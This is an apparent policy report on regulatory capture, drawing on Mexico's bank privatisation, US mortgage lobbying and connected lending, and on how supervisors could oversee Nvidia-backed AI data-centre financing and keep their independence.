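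The original terms gave the winners about a month to pay in full. They persuaded the government to extend this to five months, and used the time to borrow the money. Some borrowed it from the bank they were buying and pledged its shares as collateral. One group financed 75% of its purchase this way. If it paid the average price, the bank had lent its new owners more than twice its book value. The collateral for that loan would be worthless if the bank failed.

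Lenient accounting rules also supported the price. Suppose a borrower owed a bank $100 million and had missed $15 million in interest payments. Under ordinary standards, the whole loan would count as non-performing, but in Mexico only the $15 million did. The bank could also add that interest to the loan and record it as income. Haber recalculated the share of bad loans to include those that had been rolled over.

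| | As the banks declared | Including rolled-over loans |
|---|---|---|
| December 1991 | 3.6% | 13.5% |
| December 1994 | 6.1% | 17.1% |
| December 1996 | 5.7% | 32.5% |

The last figure is 52.6% if he also counts the loans that the state had taken over by December 1996. The first row matters for deciding whom to blame because the sale was only half finished in December 1991, so the new owners must have inherited many of those loans from the state.

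The banks had capital of only 6% to 7% of their assets while their lending grew by about 24% a year. In 1991, 13.5% of loans were bad, and losing half the value of those loans would have used up roughly all of a bank's capital. The December 1994 devaluation therefore hit banks that were already close to failing.

Hardly anyone had both the means and a reason to stop this. The supervisor, the National Banking Commission, was inexperienced, couldn't collect data from banks promptly, and lacked the authority and independence to supervise them properly. Bank directors had little of their own money at stake. Depositors had no reason to worry, because the central bank announced in 1993 and 1994 that the deposit insurance fund would try to honour almost all the banks' debts. Until September 1995, banks with riskier loans could attract deposits by paying more interest.

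In 1995 the state began to rescue the banks. It lent them capital, helped their borrowers and replaced bad loans with government-backed notes. The deposit insurance fund at first refused to take over loans that a bank had made to its own directors or their companies. Its technical committee, made up of officials from the finance ministry, the Banking Commission and the central bank, later dropped this rule, so owners could pass their own unpaid debts to the state.

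Taxpayers bore most of the cost. In early 1997 the government expected the rescue to cost 8% of GDP, according to *Liberalization, Privatization, And Crash* (Gruben and McComb, 1997). By June 1999 the bill had reached $65 billion, roughly 15% of national income and more than five times what the sale had raised.

The evidence for capture differs from one decision to the next. The delayed payments fit the theory well, because the bankers asked for them and got them. The accounting rules look more like the work of a government that wanted a high price, though the bankers benefited later. The supervisor's poor data systems suggest a lack of resources. Dropping the ban on related loans is the most suspicious decision, since it helped a few wealthy owners at public expense. The officials may have feared that more banks would collapse, but they could have taken over those banks and left the shareholders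 with the loss, as they did elsewhere.

The government made one important decision against the industry when it licensed 17 more banks after the sale. The buyers had believed they were getting a protected market. By 1993 the market was as competitive as one split equally among ten banks, up from seven when the banks were sold. This was good for customers, but it reduced the franchise value that Hellmann and colleagues thought would keep bankers careful.

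Haber doesn't claim to know whether the bankers were mostly naive or mostly dishonest. About 1.75 million debtors joined relief programmes, which suggests that bad lending extended far beyond the owners' friends. The high default rate on related loans suggests dishonesty, but that evidence comes from the years when owners already expected to lose their banks.

### Lobbying and American mortgages

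*A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) compared American mortgage lenders that lobbied the federal government on mortgage rules with lenders that didn't. It matched lobbying reports to data on almost 9,000 lenders, which together accounted for about 90% of mortgage lending. The lenders it identified as lobbying spent roughly half a billion dollars on lobbying about these rules between 1999 and 2006.

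The lenders that lobbied made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. The average loan was 1.97 times the borrower's income, and after adjustment the ratio was about 0.15 higher at lobbying lenders, which is $9,000 more for a household earning $60,000. Areas where these lenders had gained market share faster had more overdue mortgages in 2008. Where that growth was one standard deviation higher, the share of mortgages overdue was almost 1.5 percentage points higher.

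Lobbying lenders were also about 7 percentage points more likely to receive money from the 2008 bank rescue, which went to fewer than 1% of all lenders. Many lobbying lenders were very large, so the government may have rescued some because their failure would have done more damage. The estimate accounts for size, but other differences between lenders could explain the result.

Some of Igan and colleagues' tests suggest that the link between lobbying and risky lending was specific to mortgage rules. Lenders that lobbied only on other financial issues didn't make larger loans relative to borrowers' income. When a state passed a law against predatory lending, lobbying lenders reduced their loans relative to income more than other lenders did, so the law had probably restricted them more. Still, Igan and colleagues warn against reading the results as cause and effect, since lenders that already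 liked risk had more reason to lobby. They also couldn't tell whether lenders lobbied to gain favours or because they believed the loans were safe.

Igan and colleagues report that 93% of the federal bills to tighten mortgage lending between 1999 and 2006 never became law. Well over 90% of all bills in Congress failed in those years, so this figure is not strong evidence of influence.

### Politicians and bank loans

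*Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?* (Khwaja and Mian, 2005) examines corporate loans to more than 90,000 firms in Pakistan between 1996 and 2002. It counts a firm as connected if one of its directors had stood for election. Connected firms borrowed 45% more than others and had default rates 50% higher. Only government banks favoured them. The same firm got better treatment from government banks than from private ones, and its advantage grew when the director who had stood for election won office.

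Khwaja and Mian also tested whether government banks were backing risky projects that were good for society. They found political bias at the government banks that were supposed to make a profit, but not at those with an explicit social purpose. They estimated that the bias cost 0.3% to 1.9% of GDP a year, though most of the upper figure depends on an assumption that connected firms invested the money badly. The true bias was probably larger than they measured, because they identified politicians by matching names and so missed firms connected through relatives or friends.

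Private ownership doesn't always prevent such favours. *The Political Economy of Bank Lending* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2016) studies all commercial bank loans in Mexico from 2003 to 2012, when the banks were private. It compares each firm's loans when a senator from its state chaired an important committee with its loans when none did.

The effects on loan terms were small. Connected firms borrowed 0.7% more, and their interest margin over the benchmark was 5% lower, according to *The political economy of bank lending*, the researchers' World Bank summary. They were 12% more likely to default. (These are relative changes, so a 5% chance of default would become 5.6%.) Firms in the senator's town, or in an industry the committee dealt with, borrowed about 2.7% more.

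Banks that made more loans to connected firms also got more business lending to government bodies, which suggests an exchange of favours. The banks' estimated net gain was 1.6% of their annual income. Extra defaults wasted only 0.004% of GDP a year, compared with 0.15% to 0.30% in Pakistan. Connected firms also hired more people, so some of the loans probably paid for useful investment.

Both studies measure politicians' influence over banks. Neither shows a bank influencing its supervisor, although a politician who can get a loan for a friend may also be able to get an inspection delayed. Igan and colleagues cite work by Claudio Raddatz and Matías Braun that comes closer to showing capture, because it suggests that some politicians gave banks favourable regulation in return for a later seat on a bank's board.

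### When governments went against the industry

Stigler's critics accept that capture happens but doubt that it is the rule. A ProMarket essay on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists five weaknesses, the first being that "Stigler overclaims" in his most famous sentence. The economist Sam Peltzman defended a milder version of Stigler's claim (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). A rule can make the public safer and still help large firms, which can afford the paperwork better than small ones. Dodd-Frank, the American banking reform of 2010, made banks safer but also drove out many smaller ones. The fact that a rule benefits large banks is therefore weak evidence that they wrote it.

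Lenders in the United States opposed state laws against predatory lending. North Carolina passed one in 1999, and by 2007 all but six states had one. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal supervisor of national banks, gave lenders some of what they wanted by exempting national banks from many of these laws. It argued that a national bank needs a single set of rules, a reasonable argument that the banks also preferred.

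Mexico tightened its rules too. From 1997 banks had to count an entire overdue loan as bad, and set aside its full value if they hadn't checked the borrower's credit record. The government also opened the largest banks to foreign buyers, whom it had kept out of the 1991 auctions to protect Mexican bidders. Foreign banks' share of the banking system rose from 1% in 1991 to 74%, according to *These Are the Good Old Days* (Haber and Musacchio, 2013).

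Mexico's reforms and Dodd-Frank both came after a crisis, when the losses were large enough for the public to notice. Mexico's bank rescue caused so much anger that it held up the 1999 budget for nearly nine months. By then many of the bankers who might have resisted the new rules had lost their banks.

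## Who could supervise compute financing and how to keep them independent

Mexico tightened its banking rules only after the public had paid for a collapse. Compute financing hasn't caused losses on that scale, so officials could still act before any such losses occur. In the US, however, who supervises a financier depends on what kind of company the financier is, and a deal like the one in Ohio can involve almost every kind.

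### Who supervises which financier

The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies, which own most US banks, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Fed therefore supervises the parent companies of JPMorgan's and Goldman's banks, SB Energy's two advisers in Ohio. The OCC examines JPMorgan's main bank because it has a national charter, while the Fed and New York State examine Goldman's because it has a state charter. Bank examiners can read a bank's loan files, including any contract that the public sees only in redacted form.

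Bank supervisors can also learn something about private credit, because banks lend to the funds that provide it. Banks' commitments to private credit funds, hedge funds and similar firms passed $2.6 trillion in 2025, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr*. But examiners depend on what the funds tell the banks, and the OCC warned in its *Semiannual Risk Perspective Spring 2026* (2026) that some funds' loans may be weaker than they look. Funds increasingly restructure loans or let borrowers add unpaid interest to the debt. If a fund lends $100 million at 12% and the borrower adds all the interest to the debt, the fund will record a loan of about $140 million after three years without having received any payments.

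State regulators supervise insurers. Most states follow a model law that requires a life insurer to notify its regulator before lending 3% or more of its assets to an affiliate. An insurer with $200 billion of assets could therefore lend an affiliate almost $6 billion without this notice. The law presumes that two companies are affiliates if one holds at least 10% of the other's votes. If an insurer's parent held 8% of an AI cloud company, the insurer's loan to that company might not count as a loan to an affiliate.

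The SEC enforces disclosure by public companies and examines the advisers that run private funds. In 2023 it adopted rules requiring these advisers to send investors quarterly statements of fees and performance, but a federal appeals court struck the rules down a year later. The SEC often acts long after a deal. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Has Become a Banker to the AI Boom* describes the SEC's complaint that Lucent had given distributors off-the-books guarantees. The SEC filed it in 2004, about four years after the sales.

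The FTC can order almost any company to answer questions, even without suspecting wrongdoing, and it used this power to study cloud partnerships. The FTC and the Justice Department can also challenge mergers and exclusive contracts, but neither judges whether a lender could survive a default.

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 to watch for risks that cross these boundaries. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the heads of the Fed, the OCC, the SEC and several other agencies vote. The FTC isn't a member. The council can put a company that isn't a bank under Fed supervision, but only if at least 85% of its revenue or assets are financial. Nvidia earns nearly all its revenue from chips and related equipment, and would fall far short of that threshold. One of its financing platforms might meet it, but the council has used this power sparingly. In 2018 it released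 Prudential, the last such company still under Fed supervision.

### What each agency could see in Ohio

| Agency | Could see | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Bank groups' loans to SB Energy, its vehicles and the funds that finance them | Loans from funds and insurers with no bank involved |
| OCC | Loans from national banks | Loans from Goldman's state-chartered bank |
| State insurance regulators | Debt that insurers in their own state hold | Insurers in other states and the rest of the loan |
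| SEC | SB Energy's filings, fund advisers' books and, on request, Nvidia's unredacted guarantee | Banks' credit files and most of SoftBank's dealings abroad |
| FTC and Justice Department | Exclusivity terms and shareholder rights, if they order the companies to provide them | Which lenders would bear a loss |
| Oversight council | Whatever its members share | Contracts that no member has requested |

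None of these agencies supervises OpenAI's finances, although the whole campus depends on OpenAI's rent. OpenAI would have to publish audited accounts if it sold shares to the public, but the SEC checks whether a company has described its risks properly, not whether it is taking too many.

Supervisors could also examine every part of the deal and still miss the main danger. A bank's examiner would ask whether Nvidia could pay the guarantee on the building the bank had financed. If each of the nine buildings accounts for about $11.7 billion, Nvidia could pay for one with less than three weeks of its latest quarter's profit. Examiners at nine different lenders could each correctly conclude that Nvidia could pay, without anyone asking whether it could pay for all nine in a year when its own sales had collapsed.

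Something similar happened with Archegos, an American family investment firm that borrowed from several banks to bet on a few companies' shares. Each bank knew about its own loans but not how much Archegos had borrowed elsewhere against the same shares. When the firm failed in March 2021, the banks together lost more than $10 billion. Their supervisors were in different countries, and none had added up the firm's positions across the banks.

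### Britain, the EU and the Financial Stability Board

British authorities have an advantage because the Bank of England supervises both banks and insurers, and one of its committees monitors the whole financial system. In December 2025 the Bank began an exercise with banks and private fund managers to test how they would behave together in a severe downturn. This would reveal combined losses that separate examinations would not show. Britain's competition authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI but dropped the case in March 2025 because it concluded Microsoft didn't control OpenAI.

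In the euro area, the European Central Bank supervises the largest banks and national authorities supervise funds. Since April 2026, EU law has limited borrowing by funds that make loans. A fund that investors can't leave early may have total exposures of up to three times its net assets, so with €1 billion from investors it could hold €3 billion of loans. The law also bans these funds from lending to their own managers. That ban wouldn't stop Harbour, the lender in the opening example, because Harbour owned only a fifth of the company it wanted to support.

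The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies. Its work on private credit, which it took up again in May 2026, is relevant because money for compute crosses borders easily. American life insurers pass some of their policies to reinsurers in Bermuda, and SoftBank is Japanese. Hindustan Times reports that Nvidia has promised to be the customer of last resort for two Australian cloud companies. Australian supervisors would oversee any Australian bank that lent to those companies. But the board can only recommend rules, and a country that wants to attract data centres can ignore them.

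### What officials had done by December 2026

The US Federal Reserve has begun to measure AI debt, but its monitoring does not limit what financiers can do. In November 2025 two Fed policymakers, Philip Jefferson and Lisa Cook, said they would monitor the borrowing, according to Treasury Today's *Fed governors explore AI financial-stability risk* (2025). Cook was worried about complicated loans that had never been through a full credit cycle. A year later the Fed published its first totals for data-centre debt and concluded that the links between the companies "create vulnerabilities that necessitate close monitoring", as Schroeder quotes it. Lichtenberg reports that Fed staff have also begun to model what would happen if AI disappointed investors.

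Hill (2026) reports that on 13 November a leading US banking regulator warned that banks financing the AI buildout could face credit risks from opaque funding, hardware that loses value quickly and opposition to data centres. Opposition to data centres gets less attention than chip prices. If a town blocks a data centre for two years, the developer may owe interest the whole time, while a guarantee that starts with the lease pays nothing during the delay.

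The OCC's assessment of bank lending that week was calmer. Newsroom America's *OCC Flags Credit, Market, Compliance and Operational Risks* (2026) summarises a report dated a day earlier, which judged credit risk at the OCC's banks "modest overall". The summary treats AI as a business tool and a cyber threat, and doesn't mention loans to data centres. Both assessments can be right, because a bank can have few bad loans today and still be building up risky ones. But the OCC has also been trying to reduce the burden of examinations, and more banks with up to $6 billion of assets can now go 18 months between them. This change matters little for a $10 billion construction loan, because banks of that size couldn't make one, though they could buy small pieces of it.

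The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 4 November, is a framework for examining how banks use AI in their own business. It doesn't cover loans to companies that build AI.

Barr, the Fed governor who gave the Milan speech, thinks supervision is moving in the wrong direction. According to American Banker, he voted against recent changes to bank rules and called them the biggest deregulation since the 2008 crisis. Supporters of the changes reasonably worry that strict rules push lending into private credit. Barr replies that trouble in private credit funds will reach the banks anyway, so the banks need enough capital to withstand it. In November he still described large banks' high capital as a "bulwark against spillovers", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*.

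Executives in Taiwan's chip industry expect the US government to introduce new rules or a formal monitoring system for supplier financing, Open Magazine reports. One of them thinks the government could require Nvidia to disclose more about its agreements and write clearer terms. The executives didn't name an agency or a proposal, so lenders can't count on anyone requiring the missing information soon.

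Holovach (2026), in *Banks financing the AI build-out should learn from power markets*, argues that lenders cannot see what the chips they finance produce, and proposes reporting standards like those for electricity. A lender can check how much electricity a power station generates, and would similarly benefit from knowing what share of a data centre's chips were busy and how much customers paid per hour. If chips that should be busy 80% of the time were busy only 40% of the time, the lender would have a warning months before a missed payment. But developers would object that usage figures reveal their plans to rivals, so the figures would probably have to go to lenders and supervisors in confidence.

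Supervisors have no agreed measure of supplier financing. Seligson and Barbuscia report in *Bond traders agonise over $70 bn of shadow credit backstops* that, before August, investors were worrying about $70 billion of residual value guarantees at the major AI companies. Hindustan Times puts Nvidia's recent backstops alone at about $230 billion, including $125 billion that Nvidia might offer through its Wall Street platforms but hasn't promised. In October, Nvidia reported a maximum of $118 billion for its guarantees. Foroohar, in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, puts all of Nvidia's vendor financing at almost $700 billion, which must include much more than guarantees. A supervisor could help by defining which promises count as supplier financing and publishing the total every quarter.

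### The government's own interests

The US government earns money from several of the companies it would supervise, so someone outside the government should be able to check its decisions. These interests don't show that any official has protected a company.

The gas plant that will power the Ohio campus is part of Japan's promise to invest $550 billion in the US. Under a memorandum signed in September 2025, the two governments split a project's cash equally until Japan has received an agreed amount, after which the US takes 90%. If the plant produced $3 billion a year after costs, the US would receive $1.5 billion a year at first and $2.7 billion later. The Commerce Department, which is responsible for the investments, therefore has a reason to want the campus full. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government. The administration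 argues that Japan's money rebuilds American industry and gives taxpayers a return.

In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of Intel, the American chipmaker, mostly in exchange for subsidies it had already promised. It received 433 million shares, so it gains $433 million for every $1 rise in Intel's share price. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that taxpayers who pay for the subsidies should share in the gains. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A month later Nvidia announced that it would invest $5 billion in Intel. The FTC had to review that purchase while another part of the government stood to profit from it, and cleared it in December. Nvidia's stake was small enough that the FTC might well have cleared it without this conflict of interest.

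In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip there if the government received 25%. Officials said the sales would support American jobs and keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Critics replied that a licensing office can't weigh a security risk neutrally if the Treasury is paid for each approval. The government's financial interest might have been shrinking by late 2026, since Foroohar expects Nvidia's sales to China to go away.

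MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirates' national security adviser. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that, just before Trump took office, a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. A few months after the purchase, the administration agreed to let the Emirates buy large numbers of advanced chips. The White House denied that there was a conflict and said that Trump's children managed his assets in a trust. The timing doesn't prove that one deal led to the other. The law that bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances exempts the president, so no ethics office could have ruled on the alleged conflict.

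Officials below the president can receive waivers from conflict-of-interest rules. David Sacks, an investor who advised Trump on AI, got them after selling many of his holdings. In November 2025, The New York Times counted at least 449 stakes he still held in companies with ties to AI. Sacks disputed the article, and the White House said his experience made him valuable. Both sides may have a point, because the people who understand this market best have usually made money in it. But someone who owned no shares in the companies could have made the decisions after consulting him.

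Job moves create a similar problem. In September 2026 Trump and six companies, including Nvidia and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees, according to Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Clayton once ran the SEC, so he knows disclosure law well. He also chaired the board of Apollo, one of the six firms in Nvidia's financing plan, until 2025. Federal rules generally keep officials out of matters involving a former employer for a year, but that year had passed when he took the new job. He may have no remaining interest in Apollo, but the public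 would need to see his financial disclosures to know.

Supervisors can also come under pressure from the president. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook, who chaired the Fed's committee on financial stability, over allegations of mortgage fraud that she denied. The courts let her stay while she challenged the decision. Earlier that year he had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners and ordered independent agencies to submit important rules to the White House. The order covers the Fed's supervision of banks but not its decisions on interest rates. The administration argues that voters choose a president to direct the executive branch and can't hold an independent regulator to account. That is a serious argument about democracy, but presidential control could expose examiners to pressure when their findings might lower the value of the government's own investments.

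### Which safeguards work

**Funding.** A supervisor that relies on fees from the companies it examines may fear losing the largest ones. Before it failed in 2008, the savings bank Washington Mutual paid 12% to 15% of the Office of Thrift Supervision's budget. Senate investigators found that the agency's examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank in five years, but the agency hardly ever forced the bank to fix them. The agency also believed in light regulation, so money may not have been the only reason for its leniency. Congress abolished the agency after the financial crisis.

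A supervisor funded by a legislature can be pressured through its budget. Fannie Mae, the government-backed mortgage company, had a separate supervisor whose annual budget needed approval from Congress. The supervisor later reported that in 2004 Fannie's lobbyists tried to have that budget cut until the agency replaced its director. A levy fixed by law would be harder for legislators or the industry to manipulate. A levy of 0.01% on the $680 billion of advanced-computing debt from the first ten months of 2026 would have raised $68 million, enough for about 225 staff at $300,000 each including overheads. The law should set the agency's budget separately from the levy's revenue, so that the agency wouldn't lose money by blocking a loan.

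**Cooling-off periods.** Senior US bank examiners must wait a year after leaving their agency before joining a bank they were responsible for examining. Research on officials who move to private firms has mixed results. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

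These findings are compatible, because a lawyer can impress the whole market by being tough, while someone who wants a job at one particular firm may go easy on it. The findings suggest banning officials from moving to firms they supervised but allowing moves elsewhere. In compute finance, the ban would have to cover Nvidia's financing partners as well as Nvidia. Too long a ban would also deter the few people who understand both chip leases and bank capital, and agencies need these specialists.

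Banning officials from owning individual shares is simpler. The Fed has done this for its senior officials since 2022, after trading by two regional Fed presidents became a scandal. Officials can still save through broad funds. Those funds own Nvidia too, but a decision about one company would not change their value much.

**Published contacts.** After 2010, US agencies published lists of their meetings on new financial rules. Kimberly Krawiec used these lists in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013) to study the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' trading with their own money. She found that financial companies, their trade groups and their lawyers accounted for about 93% of the meetings. Publishing the lists made it possible to show this imbalance but didn't correct it, and a list can't show what anyone said or whether it changed the rule. A supervisor of compute finance should publish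 the subject of each meeting and any document the company handed over, except genuine trade secrets.

Supervisors need the power to demand contracts, because companies have little reason to volunteer those that could embarrass them. The FTC's orders to cloud companies and developers, for example, revealed a restriction on where one developer could launch its models. In Ohio, an agency would need the lease and the other terms that Nvidia withheld.

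**Auditors the firm doesn't choose.** The best evidence for any of these safeguards comes from an experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it.

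For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Valuing a chip lease also takes more judgement than measuring smoke, so an inspector repeating the work could get a different answer in good faith.

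Credit ratings show that who pays matters even when the work requires judgement. In the early 1970s Moody's charged bond issuers, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's ratings were higher until 1974, when Standard & Poor's also began to charge issuers. Standard & Poor's ratings then rose and the gap disappeared. Issuers still pay for most ratings, including those on compute debt. A portfolio manager quoted by Seligson and Barbuscia complained that companies were designing guarantees to get "preferential treatment from rating agencies".

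Outside reviewers and a second agency also need to check the supervisor. In 2008, after the California bank IndyMac had failed, the Treasury's inspector general found that a senior official at the Office of Thrift Supervision had let it backdate $18 million of new capital to look healthier than it was. An inspector who reviewed a sample of large approvals every year might have caught this earlier. Inspectors also need protection against dismissal. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

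A second agency can correct a lenient one, as long as the company can't choose between them. Federal supervisors were tougher than state ones when the two took turns examining the same banks. But in 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision by changing its charter. A data-centre owner shouldn't be able to switch supervisors by moving a loan from a bank to an insurer that the same group owns.

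### Three possible designs

| | Agencies share data | One lead supervisor | Accredited private reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law | Little for a basic version | Yes | Yes, if reviews are compulsory |
| Who sees the whole deal | The agency that combines the data | The supervisor | The reviewer, one deal at a time |
| Power to stop a deal | Existing powers over each firm | Whatever Congress grants | None, but lenders could insist on a clean review |
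| Main danger | Nobody acts on the data | A few large companies or the White House capture it | Reviewers want repeat business |
| Most useful safeguard | A named agency with a deadline | Fixed funding and a second agency | Random assignment and repeat checks |

**Sharing data** could start soonest, because American bank supervisors already do it when they jointly review loans of at least $100 million shared by three or more supervised lenders. A single team assesses each borrower. The supervisors could extend this to compute by giving each data-centre vehicle an identification number and listing its lenders, guarantors and tenants. The oversight council's research office can demand data from financial companies, by subpoena if necessary, but not from chipmakers. The SEC or the FTC would have to obtain chipmakers' data and have the legal right to pass it on.

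Nobody would be responsible for acting on the data. If the combined list showed that lenders were relying on $200 billion of guarantees from Nvidia, the Fed could tell banks to hold more capital against the guaranteed loans. But insurance regulators might do nothing, and the loans would then move to insurers. The Treasury secretary chairs the council, so the government's investments could also influence what the council discusses.

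**A lead supervisor** could set one rule for everyone, such as a single cap on the total guarantees, shares and rent-back promises a supplier can have with one developer. But Britain's experience shows that a single authority isn't enough. The Financial Services Authority supervised almost all of British finance from 2001, and admitted after Northern Rock's collapse in 2007 that it had supervised the bank badly. A compute supervisor would also oversee perhaps a dozen large companies, each of which could afford more lawyers than the whole agency. Fannie Mae's supervisor was in a similar position, with only Fannie and one rival to watch.

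**Private reviewers** could provide expertise that an agency can't afford to keep on staff. A public body would license them, assign each one to a deal and repeat some of their work. The developer and its financiers would pay for the reviews through a common fund. A reviewer might examine whether a guarantee was worth what the lenders assumed, and whether any contract gave a financier a say over model releases. But few firms have the skills, and most of those already work for Nvidia, a hyperscaler or a large bank. The public body would probably have to accept firms that have done some work for these companies, and exclude only those with recent or valuable contracts.

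Under any of these designs, a government would have to decide how much supervision the risk deserves. Foroohar argues that vendor financing tends to make booms and busts worse but rarely causes a full financial crisis. She adds that American railways benefited farmers and the wider economy in the long run, despite some reckless loans. On that view, a new regulator with power over every chip lease would cost more than it saved. The argument is weaker if the lenders are insured banks and life insurers, because their losses can fall on other insurers or taxpayers.

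The most sensible start would be for the agencies to share data under a deadline and for the Fed to publish the total that lenders expect each guarantor to cover. The Fed has no stake in Intel or the Ohio power plant, but it would need protection from the White House. Randomly assigned reviewers could check the largest deals. Congress could set a trigger for appointing a lead supervisor, such as one guarantor backing more than a fixed share of the debt held by banks and insurers. Agreeing on that share would be easier now than after a guarantor has failed.
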